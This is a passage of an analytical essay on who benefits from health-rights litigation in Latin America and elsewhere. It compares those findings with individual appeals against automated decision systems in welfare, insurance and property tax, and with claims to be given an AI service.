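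A few very expensive claims could also account for most of the total. At nearly R$13 million per child, about 125 refused claims for the gene therapy Elevidys would come to R$1.6 billion. Once Anvisa suspended the drug in 2025, the government had good reason to fight those claims, as it would have under the old rules. Repeating Wang and colleagues' time series with September 2024 as month zero would be a sounder test. Patients used to win more than nine in ten cases, so if judges are applying the criteria even half-heartedly, the drop in their success rate should be easy to see.

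The criteria will also leave many suits unaffected, because they apply to medicines that the SUS hasn't adopted. In the industry-funded study that Collucci reported, 57.5% of the medicines patients requested already had Conitec's endorsement. Those patients face delays by the SUS, which requiring better evidence doesn't address.

### Who can meet the stricter standard

The main objection to the new criteria is that they shut out the people with the fewest resources. Carvalho, a judge and anaesthetist who used to coordinate a NATJUS unit, and Tomelin, a lawyer, call the evidence requirement a "devil's proof", a legal term for something practically impossible to prove. Marques and Corrêa, who work for the Federal Public Defender's Office, and Alves also observe that the STF's health rulings have become increasingly technical.

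Carvalho and Tomelin's argument combines two problems. The first is that some rare diseases have too few patients for a large randomised trial, and trials for some fast-moving cancers come too late. Claimants with these illnesses will struggle however good their lawyers are, which may be unfair to people with rare diseases but doesn't favour the rich. The second is that even when good trials exist, somebody has to find them, explain why the listed medicines aren't suitable, and write a convincing medical report. A patient with a private specialist can get this done far more easily than one who sees a different SUS doctor at each visit.

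The criteria contain two partial remedies. NATJUS gives the judge an expert opinion that the patient doesn't have to pay for, so the patient's own specialist should matter less where the unit is good. The sixth condition excludes people who could pay for the medicine themselves, which should remove some better-off claimants. The old rules were easier for everybody to meet, including the patients with private doctors whom Ferraz worried about.

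Researchers have not yet compared the claimants who won before and after September 2024 by income or type of lawyer, so older data are only a rough guide. In Rio Grande do Sul in 2008, 41% of suits asked only for on-formulary medicines, to which the six conditions wouldn't have applied. In Paraná, where most claimants had modest incomes and a public defender, only 14.5% of the medicines requested were on the national list. Most of those claimants would have had to meet the six conditions with a public defender and whatever report their doctor was willing to write. Poor patients would therefore probably lose a good deal in places like Paraná and much less in places like Rio Grande do Sul.

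In July 2025 the National Council of Justice's dashboard showed 264,114 new suits over public health care and 241,512 over private plans, according to Carvalho and Tomelin. The quarter of Brazilians with private plans accounted for nearly half of the suits. Until the 2025 ruling in ADI 7265, they could also win unlisted treatments with weaker evidence than SUS patients needed. The ruling narrowed that gap by making it harder for plan members to win these treatments, without helping SUS patients.

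People who challenge AI decisions could face the same difficulty over proof. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that complainants argue, among other grounds, that other, equally well-supported models would have decided the other way. Very few people could show that without a statistician. A court that asked for such proof and had no technical unit of its own would keep out weak complaints, as limits on abusive data requests in Europe are meant to do, but also most people who couldn't afford an expert.

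## Comparisons between countries and case studies of collective orders

The STF set criteria in 2024 to make judges choose better among the people who sue, but courts can also issue rulings that reach people who never sue. If Brinks and Gauri are right, such rulings will do more for poor people than individual orders that cost the same, especially where the treatment is cheap and an organisation keeps checking on officials. Some researchers have estimated who benefited from litigation in several countries, and others have followed single collective orders for years to see what governments did about them.

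### Who benefited in four countries

*The Law's Majestic Equality* covers health and education cases in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Brazil. Brinks and Gauri used cases that researchers had collected in each country, not a random sample of all lawsuits. They estimated how many people benefited, including people who had not sued, and what share of them belonged to the poorest 40% of the population. By this measure, litigation is pro-poor if that share is above 40%, neutral if it is 40%, and regressive if it is below 40%.

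The last column of the table, calculated from their shares, compares the chance that a person in the poorest 40% benefited with the chance that a person in the other 60% did.

| Cases | Share of beneficiaries who were in the poorest 40% | Chance of benefiting, relative to the other 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, health | 36% | 0.84 |
| Brazil, education | at least 78% | at least 5.3 |
| South Africa | about 81% | 6.4 |
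| India | 84% | 7.9 |
| India without school meals | about 25% | 0.5 |

Brazil's health lawsuits are estimated to be only slightly regressive. The schooling of São Paulo's claimants would suggest a larger gap, but the estimate probably shows a smaller one in part because it includes people who got a medicine after officials changed their policy. The benchmark also makes litigation look fairer than it is. Poor people are ill more often, so a health service that divided care according to need would give them more than 40% of it.

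The poorest 40% made up 84% of India's beneficiaries almost entirely because of one programme. In 2001 the Supreme Court ordered state governments to serve cooked lunches in government primary schools, which have an enormous number of pupils, most of them from poor families. Without school meals, the poorest 40% made up only about 25% of India's beneficiaries in Brinks and Gauri's table, so the rest of India's cases were more regressive than Brazil's health suits. To raise that share from 25% to 84%, the programme must have supplied nearly four-fifths of India's beneficiaries, even if every child it fed was poor.

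An average that depends so heavily on the school meals programme is a poor guide to the effect of the next collective ruling. The programme was not necessarily a fluke, though, because lawyers who pursue broad rulings may well win many modest cases and one huge one.

A broad ruling helps whoever uses the service it concerns, as with the malpractice rulings in India, so collective reach doesn't by itself favour the poor. Brazil's education cases were more collective than its health suits, but their 78% is probably also partly due to richer Brazilians tending to send their children to private schools. The same should be true of AI systems. Repairing a faulty AI system used in welfare would mainly help poor people, while repairing one that scores mortgage applications would mainly help people with enough money to consider buying a home.

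The estimates also count people regardless of the value of what they received, so a child's lunches and a year of cancer treatment weigh the same. And Brinks and Gauri say they measure the *potential* effect on the poor, which can be much larger than the actual effect. In South Africa, the programme that followed the nevirapine ruling reached only an estimated 30% of the women who needed the drug, according to Rutschman's *On the Judicialization of Health*.

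When a ruling is only partly carried out, this can change who benefits as well as how many people do. Suppose that 81 of every 100 women entitled to nevirapine were poor, which is South Africa's overall share. If clinics reached only 30 of them, including all 19 better-off women, just 11 of the 30 (37%) would be poor. This is the worst case, and public clinics mostly serve poor women. But it shows that a ruling that would be strongly pro-poor if fully carried out can be roughly neutral in practice.

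### Rulings that favoured the middle class

Landau (2012), in *The Reality of Social Rights Enforcement*, argues that most enforcement of social rights has helped middle-class and richer people, and that the choice of remedy largely determines who benefits. Landau chose Colombia's Constitutional Court as the main case because it seemed the least likely to fit this argument. Its judges had unusually strong powers and had said from the start that they wanted to help the poor.

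The key evidence on individual suits is a 2003 study by the Procuraduría, an official watchdog over Colombian public bodies. It estimated that members of the contributory insurance plan, who generally have formal jobs, were 35% of the population but filed 73% of health tutelas. Members of the subsidised plan were 23% of the population and filed 3%. Another 38%, generally also very poor, had links to the health system but belonged to neither plan, and filed 13%. Per head, contributory members filed about eight times as many tutelas as the two poorer groups combined.

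This is a serious problem for the prediction that simpler procedures bring in poorer claimants. The subsidised plan's smaller package explains only part of the gap, because its members could sue for about half the benefits that contributory members could but filed only a sixteenth as many tutelas per head. Landau thinks middle-class people were much more likely to know their rights and be able to afford court. Finding out that they can sue may be harder for claimants than suing.

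Landau's article also criticises the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, who had recommended that courts point out violations and leave the remedy to politicians. In *A Response to David Landau* (2012), Tushnet nevertheless agrees with Landau about individual suits. Charities and public agencies can teach poor people about their rights and give them lawyers, but Tushnet doubts that they will ever have enough money to offset the middle class's advantages. The evidence from Rio Grande do Sul, where public defenders brought most of the suits, is more encouraging.

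Landau makes the same criticism of orders that strike down laws. In the late 1990s, interest rates of about 33% put more than 200,000 Colombians at risk of losing their homes, and in 1999 the Court struck down the whole system of housing finance. Congress passed a replacement that gave homeowners public money to refinance their loans, and the Court then capped the interest rate for everyone. An economist whom Landau cites calculated that the smallest mortgages were 78% of the total but received only 51% of the new subsidies. The larger mortgages therefore got over three times as much each, on average. The poorest Colombians mostly rented or borrowed informally, so they got nothing.

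The next year, during the same economic crisis, the government planned a 9% raise for public employees who earned less than twice the minimum wage and no raise for the rest. The Court required a raise that at least matched inflation for all of them, about 600,000 people. Newspapers pointed out that most government workers were fairly well off and that the money would come out of social spending. In 2001, after most of the judges had been replaced, the Court kept the guarantee for low-paid workers but let the government hold back raises for better-paid ones.

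An order blocking a cut can only protect people who already have something to lose, and in much of Latin America those are people with formal jobs. Landau also suspects political motives, because the judge who wrote two of the main housing rulings ran for vice-president soon after leaving the Court. Rulings can favor better-off people outside Latin America too. Flood and Gross, who compared health rights in 16 countries, describe a Canadian case in which the Supreme Court struck down Quebec's ban on private health insurance because public patients waited too long. That ruling helps only people who can pay for private care.

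Landau has since become more cautious. *Socioeconomic Rights in Latin America* (Landau 2023) describes the claim that litigation harms the poor as "difficult" to establish, and notes that scholars still dispute how far litigation favours the better-off. The weaker argument that courts spend much of their time on people who aren't the neediest is more convincing.

### Colombia's T-760

Landau's answer to the problem is stronger remedies, particularly structural orders such as ruling T-760, one of the best-known examples. By 2008, health cases made up about half of the tutelas that Colombia's Constitutional Court heard. Manuel José Cepeda, the judge who wrote the ruling, told Landau that officials had in effect left the courts to run the health system ("We were the bureaucracy"). The judges also worried that better-off people filed most of the claims. Rutschman cites an estimate that health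 litigation cost the country $1.48 million in 2001 and $344 million in 2008, though its high drug prices contributed to the increase.

The structural part of T-760 had four main aims. The government had to give members of the subsidised plan the same benefits as contributory members, a goal legislators set in the 1993 reform but never achieved. It also had to update the benefits every year, repair the system that reimbursed insurers for care outside the package, and extend insurance to everyone. The Court left the details to the government.

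A panel of three judges then kept the case open. One law clerk worked on it full time, with four or five technical staff. The panel collected information from ministries, official watchdogs and civil society groups, issued follow-up orders, and held public hearings where it pressed officials about delays. It rarely used its power to punish officials for contempt.

Landau reported in 2012 that the agency redesigning the benefits was working very slowly and probably lacked influence within the government. But regulators extended the full package to children in the subsidised plan and then, by mid-2012, to adults. More than 20 million people, most of them poor, became entitled to the same benefits as formal workers without filing anything. A 2015 law entitled patients, in principle, to any care not on the government's list of exclusions.

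On paper, equal benefits for 20 million people are worth far more to poor Colombians than the tutelas they were filing. The government had missed its goal of equal benefits for fifteen years before the ruling but met it within four years afterwards, so the Court probably deserves much of the credit. The rest of the record is weaker. According to Landau, the Court's 2018 review found only "medium" or "low" compliance in many areas.

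The Court had asked the ministry to count health tutelas and reduce them, but the number filed rose. Colombians filed 142,957 in 2008, the year of the ruling, according to the Ombudsman's figures that Landau cites. The number fell below 100,000 in 2010 but then climbed, and by 2025 it was more than twice the 2008 figure. Tutelas about other matters roughly tripled over the same period, so health's share of all tutelas fell from 41.5% to about a third.

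By the Court's own measure, T-760 has failed, but the measure isn't very good. Once poor Colombians had the full package, they could sue for more care when an insurer refused it, so part of the increase could come from people using their new benefits. Repeating the 2003 study of who files tutelas would test this. If members of the subsidised plan still file only a small share, the new package has not led them to use the courts, and the increase comes mostly from the same people as before.

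A less hopeful explanation is that T-760 did more to change what insurers owed than to make them deliver it. From 2006 to 2008, 53.4% of the treatments people requested in health tutelas were already in their package. Landau blames a regulator that did very little to police the insurers. The four aims mostly concern what the package contains and who pays for it. Insurers can still save money by refusing care and supplying it only to patients who sue, whatever the package contains.

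### Orders without close supervision

Most collective orders get much less attention from judges than T-760 did. Brazilian sewage cases are the best-documented example, because de Barcellos counted them instead of picking out famous ones. *Sanitation Rights, Public Law Litigation, and Inequality* reports a search of 32 Brazilian courts' databases for decisions from January 2003 to March 2013, which found 258 on demands that governments or public companies collect or treat sewage. Public prosecutors, who can sue the government in the public interest, filed 87% of the cases.

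Sewage seems an ideal subject for collective litigation. Poor neighbourhoods are the most likely to lack sewers, everyone nearby benefits when they get them, and hardly anyone would pay for a lawsuit alone. Landau says that Brazilian judges usually reject collective claims about health care. In 76% of the sewage cases, however, they granted at least part of what the plaintiffs wanted. In about four-fifths of these, the judge set a deadline with a fine for missing it, or told the government to present a plan, which let engineers and officials decide how to do the work.

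Governments missed every original deadline, and judges generally granted their requests for more time. By the end of the study, officials had fully carried out about eight of the successful orders, or 4%. This is partly because a large sewage system can take up to 20 years to plan and build, and because defendants appealed about half of the successful orders to the highest courts, and these appeals usually delayed the work. But in some cases the plaintiffs dropped the matter after winning and returned to it only when the court asked.

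Some orders did work. After a 2008 order in Parecis, a town of almost 5,000 people in the Amazonian state of Rondônia, the water company repaired its filtration plant, and within two years everyone in the town had water. We can't know from such examples how many towns would have got their repairs anyway, and de Barcellos found no evidence that the orders brought services sooner. The more modest conclusion is that the suits forced governments to explain themselves and sometimes to seek federal money and technical help.

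The suits also missed most of the places in greatest need. In 2008, 2,495 Brazilian municipalities had no sewage collection at all. The 258 cases concerned areas in 177 municipalities, so they could have reached at most about 7% of those without sewage collection. The actual share was lower, because the 177 included state capitals, which have at least some sewers.

De Barcellos also reports that most of the suits concerned cities at or above their region's average on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The share ranged from 50% in the Southeast to about 71% in the Center-West. Like the São Paulo figures on claimants' addresses, these percentages need a baseline, because cities above the average tend to be larger and may well contain more than half of a region's people. The 7% figure is better evidence that the suits missed the poorest places.

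De Barcellos suggests that prosecutors mostly live in richer cities and know the problems there, and that people in remote towns lack the money or the knowledge to find a prosecutor. So when a public body sues, people don't have to pay for their own cases, but the public body still brings cases only in the places it knows about. An authority that investigated only the AI systems that people complained about would probably show a similar pattern.

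Costa Rica shows that individual orders need follow-up too. A judge who orders a hospital to treat one patient normally closes the file, assuming the hospital will obey. Disobeying an amparo order is a crime in Costa Rica, punishable by up to two years in prison, but Bruce Wilson and Olman Rodríguez, whose work Landau cites, found that authorities' compliance with the constitutional chamber's amparo decisions was generally low. Winners often have to wait a long time, chase the authorities or return to court.

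Patients may need as much knowledge and persistence to get an order obeyed as they needed to win it, which favours the people who were best able to sue in the first place. A court could reduce that advantage by checking on its own orders instead of waiting for complaints. Checking would take far less work for an individual order, which a hospital either has or hasn't obeyed, than for a plan to rebuild a sewage system. It would also give researchers a record of what claimants received, which they lack for most countries.

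In the Argentine case *Viceconte*, one person sought a remedy that would benefit a whole region. Argentine haemorrhagic fever is a dangerous disease that rodents spread in the country's farming region, where about 3.5 million people were at risk. A vaccine existed, but drug companies had little reason to make it for so small a market. Mariela Viceconte, who lived in the region, asked the courts to make the state produce it. In 1998 a federal appeals court agreed and made two ministers personally responsible for meeting the deadlines. Argentina did not license its own version until 2006.

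The ruling was narrow, requiring the government only to make one known vaccine. Everyone in the region stood to benefit, including farm workers who would never have sued. Officials still took eight years to comply, and the claimants' lawyers repeatedly went back to court during that time. Argentina might eventually have made the vaccine without the lawsuit, but the long delay before it makes that less likely than Brazil building its sewers without litigation.

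### When supervision works

Rodríguez-Garavito (2011), in *Beyond the Courtroom*, compares Colombian rulings on prisons, people displaced by the civil conflict, and health to explain why some collective orders work and others don't. In 1998 the Constitutional Court declared that the country's overcrowded prisons violated the constitution and ordered the government to fix them, but the court did not monitor compliance closely, and little changed. In 2004 it made a similar finding about the treatment of displaced people and supervised the government for well over a decade.

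Between three and five million people were displaced, and the state had hardly any policy for them before the ruling. The Court first made officials agree on statistics to show how displaced people were living. It then pressed for budgets and basic programmes, and held separate hearings on groups with particular problems, such as women, children and Indigenous people. Landau, relying on a study by Rodríguez-Garavito and Diana Rodríguez-Franco, reports that the government drastically increased spending and set up functioning subsidies for food, housing and health care.

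This is the clearest case of a collective order that favoured the poor, because only 14% of displaced people aged 12 or over earned the minimum wage or more. Most of them would have had little chance of winning the same benefits through individual lawsuits. A court also could not have granted some of those benefits, such as a working system of statistics, to one person.

In a later chapter, Rodríguez-Franco and Rodríguez-Garavito (2022), in *Courts, Strategic Litigation, and Social Change*, attribute the differences to what they call dialogic judicial activism, in which the court states firmly which right the government is violating but lets the government choose the policy. The court then monitors progress in public, with outside organisations taking part. The Brazilian sewage judges did the first two things, setting deadlines and leaving the engineering to officials, but they mostly extended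 missed deadlines, and nobody outside the case monitored progress.

Court supervision isn't enough by itself. The Colombian court supervised the health ruling much as it did the one on displaced people, but Landau judged in 2012 that the health ruling had been markedly less successful. One likely reason is that the court was filling a gap for displaced people, whereas in health care, insurers and a ministry with established ways of working resisted it. In 2008, Argentina's Supreme Court ordered a clean-up of the badly polluted Riachuelo river basin, with a detailed timetable and a monitoring board. Landau describes the results as mixed, with serious housing and health problems remaining for people who live nearby. A 2005 ruling on prisons in the province of Buenos Aires set up talks between officials and outside groups, but a later report found "little substantial improvement" in conditions.

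Sandra Botero's *Courts that Matter* (2024) draws on eight cases in Argentina and Colombia and some others from India. *The Policy Impact of Court Decisions in Latin America and South Asia*, Tiede's review of the book, reports that courts can change policy under certain conditions. In Botero's account, the most important are that the court sets up a way to monitor the government and that a dense network of organisations is there to use it. This fits Galanter's account of why broad rulings often go unenforced.

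These conclusions rest on a small number of cases, most of them famous. Scholars tend to study rulings that attracted attention, which makes collective orders look more effective than they usually are. In De Barcellos's count of ordinary collective orders, the results were much worse. The courts also chose which cases to supervise. If judges choose problems where they expect the government to cooperate, supervised orders will do better even if the supervision achieves nothing. And no case study can show what would have happened without the ruling. Colombia might have spent more on displaced people anyway, since their number kept growing.

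The case studies also don't compare the cost of the two kinds of order. Researchers don't know what Colombia spent on equal benefits after T-760, what it would have gained by spending the same on individual tutelas, or how poor the people in each group were, so they can't test the prediction properly. The same doubts will apply to the few group lawsuits over automated systems. Still, case studies can show who delayed an order and what got officials to act again, which averages can't. For example, they show that the sewage prosecutors lost interest after winning.

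Supervision also takes up a court's time. The Constitutional Court had to hire staff for its two big cases, both more than ten years old when Landau wrote in 2023, and it has largely stopped taking cases of that size. It has looked for less demanding methods instead. In a 2017 case about the children of one Indigenous people, it ordered changes across several programmes but left a local judge to monitor them.

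In 2013 the Court tried something else with a pension agency that was far behind in handling claims. Judges across the country were threatening the agency's officials with contempt in individual cases, which gave the agency a reason to deal first with the people who had sued. The Court suspended those sanctions for a limited period so that officials could work through the whole backlog, but the threat would return if they didn't.

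## Where claims over AI resemble claims for medicines, and where they do not

A welfare office using AI could easily end up like Colombia's pension agency, facing pressure only about the people who had complained. But most of the health evidence concerns medicines, and six features of those lawsuits probably shaped who benefited. Claimants drew on a shared, limited budget, and some people were much better able to sue than others. A prescription was enough proof, and claimants nearly always won. Each order covered one patient, and courts' decisions did little for later patients. Complaints about AI decisions share only some of these features.

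### The limited resource and who pays

Complaints about AI decisions mostly take up the time of reviewers and engineers. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), a technical study, describes human review as the limiting factor in a real audit, because a compliance team can check only a small fraction of decisions. A request for human review is therefore a little like a claim for a medicine, since both use up something other people also need.

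Claims over AI most resemble claims for medicines when they are made against public bodies such as the welfare office, where time spent on one complaint usually leaves less for other people's cases. When a bank reopens a refused loan, its shareholders or customers bear the cost, so Ferraz's worry about money leaving services for the poor hardly applies.

Private firms may not be short of reviewers' time. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, covers three insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans. One of them, CVS, estimated that approving up to 174,000 hospital admissions automatically would save at most $13.3 million in administration, or about $76 each. It put the savings from refusing 225,000 such requests at $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each.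 Many of the refusals may have been correct, but these figures give an insurer far more reason to worry about the cost of care than the cost of reviewers.

### How many people a correction helps

The biggest difference from medicines is that someone has to buy each patient's drug, whereas a corrected AI system can judge everybody correctly at almost no extra cost per person.

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, estimates each home's value to determine the owner's property tax. It shows the difference well because homeowners can appeal their estimates individually, and the county also replaced its whole system. The county used to overvalue cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, found that the machine-learning model the county introduced in Chicago in 2021 removed about half of this distortion. Without owners having to ask, the estimate for a $200,000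 home fell by about 19% relative to that for a $543,000 home, which could be worth $660 a year in tax.

Appeals had a much smaller effect. Owners of more valuable homes appealed more often and won more often, as the health studies would suggest, and owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents appealed less. But appeals lowered the estimates by only 1.2% on average, and the distortion was practically the same before and after them. Unequal access to appeals therefore did little harm in Cook County, and appeals would not have repaired the old system.

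Replacing a system doesn't always help, however. The same model brought no gain in Cook County's suburbs. In the north, the old estimates were already fairly accurate. In the south, prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods had nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, which reduced the distortion before the new model arrived. Then those prices stalled, and the new estimates for the neighbourhoods that had risen fastest were too high. Even the Chicago result is somewhat uncertain, because the county has only three reassessment areas to compare.

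A repair can also be expensive when the deployer owes people money. An engineer might fix an insurer's faulty system in a week, but the insurer would then have to pay for the care of everyone the system would have wrongly refused. It would be paying what it already owed, as Colombian insurers did when they supplied operations in the benefit package, but it would save money by correcting only the complainant's file.

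*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 disputes over AI systems. In one, about an algorithm that set hours of home care in Arkansas, officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted a general audit or a change to the algorithm. The sample consists mostly of disputes that attracted publicity, so it can't show how common this response is. People interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of public-sector AI and European law, also thought that individual complaints mainly help the individual and seldom change the system. *Push and Pushback* found that institutions changed course fairly quickly when they had a ready alternative to the system.

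The insurers' records allow a rough test of whether a deployer refuses less after losing many appeals. UnitedHealthcare, the largest of the three, refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. By January 2023 its staff were noting high levels of appeals and reversals for this care. In July 2026 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) told the company that the disparities it had found had persisted or grown worse. This counts against the hope that individual victories lead to better policy, although patients appealed only a small share of refusals, so the company was under little pressure.

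In other cases there is nothing wrong with the system. If a bank confuses a customer with someone of the same name, correcting her record helps only her, unless the bank's way of matching names has caused other mix-ups.

### Precedent

Most complaints about AI decisions will probably set even less precedent than Brazilian judgments did before 2006, because they will end in the deployer's own review. The outcome of that review usually isn't published and binds nobody, and even the deployer's next reviewer may not know about it.

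Deployers can also stop a precedent from forming. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with American public defence, which gives free lawyers to criminal defendants who can't afford one. They asked about software that the government uses as evidence, such as facial recognition and DNA analysis. Several interviewees complained that when a judge allowed them to examine the software, the prosecutors or the software company withdrew the evidence. The defendant benefits, but prosecutors can use the same software against the next defendant. Galanter expected much the same of repeat players, who settle cases that might produce an unfavourable rule.

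A precedent about an AI system may also go out of date faster than one about a drug. A drug that works for a type of kidney cancer should work for the next patient who has it. But in Cook County's southern suburbs, the overvaluation of cheap homes shrank by nearly a fifth because house prices changed, even though the county left its estimates unchanged. A 2017 ruling against the estimates would have described a problem that was somewhat different by 2020.

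### Finding out and proving it

A patient knows that she is ill, and her doctor tells her which drug she needs. Even the stricter test that some Brazilian courts used before 2024 required only a detailed report from the patient's own doctor, proof that she couldn't pay, and a registered medicine, according to Amazonas Virtual's *Estado deverá fornecer remédio para tratamento de esclerose múltipla de paciente*. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, may never learn that software ranked her. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports that American states using automated decisions failed to tell people that a decision had been made, why, or how to appeal. Laws that require notice, such as the one Colorado will apply from January 2027, should make it easier for people to find out about these decisions.

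Someone who does know about the system still has to show that it was wrong, and the deployer holds most of the evidence. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, but three of the ten equally good models the bank could have trained would have granted it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the chance the refusal was a mistake is then at least about 30%, provided that the applicant's data are correct and the bank has no good reason to prefer its own model. The applicant can't train the other models herself. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend letting people test the model on corrected data, which would help someone whose file contains an error, but they note that deployers often have little incentive to provide such evidence. In several of Pi and colleagues' cases, deployers resisted disclosure, for example by calling a formula a trade secret.

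Free lawyers may therefore achieve less in claims over AI than they did in Rio Grande do Sul, where public defenders could win with a prescription. Jin and Salehi's interviewees relied heavily on outside experts, who were hard to find and to pay for. Jin and Salehi also cite a 2019 report that individual defenders in New Orleans had until recently been handling more than 19,000 minor cases in a year. That left seven minutes per client, which is enough time to attach a prescription to a form but not to examine a model.

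Other people can reuse proof about an AI system, whereas a prescription establishes only one patient's need. Once the bank in the example has trained its ten models, it could run every rejected applicant through them at almost no extra cost. The evidence is too expensive for most individuals but quite cheap per person for an organisation that represents thousands of them. Brinks and Gauri described the same situation for nevirapine.

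Claimants also win less reliably than Brazilian patients did. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports that patients won more than 80% of appeals against Medicare Advantage refusals in 2022. But for insurance bought on the US government-run marketplaces, insurers rejected 66% of appeals in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. The Medicare figure covers care that doctors requested in advance, while only 5% of the marketplace refusals were for lack of medical need, so the appeals were probably about different things. Neither figure separates decisions made with AI from the rest. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so an 80% success rate doesn't mean that 80% of all refusals were wrong.

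### An illustrative example

In an invented example, a welfare office's AI system wrongly refuses benefits to 10,000 people, half of them better off and half poorer. 15% of the better-off group appeal, compared with 2% of the poorer group, and 80% of appeals succeed.

| | Better-off people | Poorer people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeal | 750 | 100 |
| Win | 600 | 80 |
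| Still wrongly refused | 4,400 | 4,920 |

Better-off people get 600 of the 680 corrections, or 88%, and 9,320 errors stand. Their share would be the same at any success rate, as long as both groups won equally often. If only 34% of appeals succeeded, as on the insurance marketplaces, there would be 289 corrections, and better-off people would still get 88% of them. If poorer people won 60% of their appeals instead of 80% because they had less help, the better-off share would rise to 91%.

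The appeals in this example don't hurt anyone, because without them all 10,000 errors would stand. Poorer people could still lose out if the office treated the 680 corrections as having dealt with the problem, or if its reviewers spent time on appeals that they would otherwise have spent finding other errors. If the office instead used the 850 appeals to find the fault in the system, all 10,000 people could get their money.

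### Steering reviewers towards likely complainants

Each appeal adds to the office's records of who complains and who wins. With enough of these, the office could train a model to predict who is likely to appeal, and have a human reviewer check those people's files before sending out any refusals. Even without income data, the model could probably make these predictions from addresses, occupations and whether an adviser had filled in the form.

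An office might do this to save staff time. Suppose it refuses 10,000 better-off and 10,000 poorer people, and half the refusals in each group are wrong. A reviewer needs one hour to check a refusal and always spots a mistake, while an appeal takes the staff 16 hours. Checking all the refusals in either group would take 10,000 hours. For better-off people, this would prevent 750 appeals and save 12,000 hours of work on appeals, but for poorer people it would prevent only 100 appeals and save 1,600 hours.

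An office that only wanted to save staff time would therefore check every refusal in the better-off group and none in the poorer group. This would correct all 5,000 errors in the better-off group, but 4,920 would remain in the poorer group after its 80 successful appeals. The better-off group would get 98% of the corrections. Appeals from wrongly refused people would fall from 850 to 100, so the office could accurately report an 88% drop in these appeals.

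Checking 10,000 refusals at random would find just as many errors, about 2,500 in each group. But it would prevent only 425 appeals and save 6,800 hours, less time than the checking would take. The office could prefer the other method simply because it saves more hours, without disliking poor people.

A deployer that also wanted to avoid paying out would correct errors only for people who were almost certain to appeal and win, since it would have to pay them anyway and could avoid the cost of the appeal. It would lose money by correcting every error among better-off people, because most of them would never have appealed.

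In December 2022, a group of UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using AI to "identify cases which may result in an appeal" and act on them earlier. A follow-up meeting in January 2023 ended with the question of whether machine learning could flag cases that resembled earlier appeals. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the company may have aimed to get decisions right mainly in cases likely to be appealed, rather than to reduce wrong refusals generally.

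The emails can also be read more innocently. The group wanted to understand what was driving the appeals and to collect fuller information from doctors at the start, and both could help patients who never appeal. The documents show that employees explored the idea, but they do not show that the company built such a system. A flagged patient also may not get a more generous decision, because the insurer could use the warning to prepare a refusal that will survive an appeal. At Humana, the third insurer, a medical director recommended changes to the reviewers' templates because they would help the company "to uphold a denial on appeal".

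In Medicare Advantage, a hospital or nursing home can appeal on a patient's behalf. A model trained on those appeals might favour patients of well-staffed hospitals more than rich patients. Steering favours people who complain or have someone complain for them, so how far it favours better-off people depends on how unequally complaints are spread between rich and poor.

Reviewers could use the same kind of prediction to look for errors instead. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* describes a method that scores each hiring decision for signs of bias. Reviewing the highest-scoring 5% of decisions found 55% of the applicants harmed by bias, compared with 6% for a random 5%. A deployer that can rank files by the likelihood of a complaint can probably also rank them by the likelihood of a mistake, but it has little reason to do so if it faces consequences only for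 complaints.

### Claims to be given an AI service

Provision claims resemble the medicines cases much more than challenge claims do. If a patient demanded that a public hospital read her scans with an AI system it hasn't bought, her doctor could supply the proof, the money would come from the health budget, and the order might cover only her.

A similar claim has already reached a Brazilian court. A 16-year-old in Curvelo, Minas Gerais, sued for an OrCam MyEye, a small camera that clips onto glasses and reads text aloud to people with little or no sight. Brazil's electoral court, which considered the device for its library and museum, described it in an *Autorização da Despesa* as using cameras and AI algorithms. The SUS doesn't normally supply it. In August 2026 NATJUS-TJMG, the unit that advises the state's judges, answered the judge's questions in *Nota Técnica 6350/2024*. It concluded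 that the device was suitable for the claimant but couldn't tell whether the device was cost-effective.

The evidence in the note resembles that in many medicine suits. In a study of 12 people with low vision, all managed at least nine of ten everyday tasks with the device, including some, such as reading a newspaper, that none could do without help. In another study, only 15% of patients kept using the device afterwards. The advisers did not work through the STF's 2024 conditions, which the court wrote for medicines.

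The device also resembles a medicine in that the state must buy one for each person. The newspaper Diário do Noroeste reports that the southern state of Paraná spent R$2.19 million on 147 of them, about R$14,900 each, for blind pupils in state schools, who didn't have to sue. If judges in Minas Gerais order the device one claimant at a time, who gets it there will depend on who goes to court.

Software that reads scans could be different, depending on how the hospital pays for it. If the supplier charges a flat fee of R$500,000 a year (an invented price), a court order for one patient would cost the hospital the whole fee, but treating another 9,999 patients would add nothing to it, bringing the average to R$50 each. The hospital would then have good reason to use the system for all of them, so one person's suit could help everyone. If the supplier charges for each scan, or a radiologist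 has to check every result, the hospital faces a cost for each patient, as it does with drugs. Publicly funded computing power that a government promised to everyone would also resemble drugs, because heavy use by successful claimants would leave less for other people.

Some proposals would create a general right to AI. In August 2025, OpenAI's head of policy proposed a "Right to AI" in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*. It would cover computing power, public benefit, choice, literacy, improvement and safety. OpenAI sells AI services, so it would gain from much of this. *Position* (2025), an academic paper, bases a right to AI on the human right to share in scientific progress. It calls for people and communities to have real influence over AI systems as well as access to them.

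Malta has gone further in practice without creating a right that people can enforce in court. Under a May 2026 agreement with OpenAI, every citizen who completes a short course gets a year of ChatGPT Plus, the company's paid chatbot, according to *Access to Artificial Intelligence as an Economic Advantage*, an essay by the law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec. Taking a course is far easier than suing, but the requirement probably still favours people with spare time and some confidence with computers.

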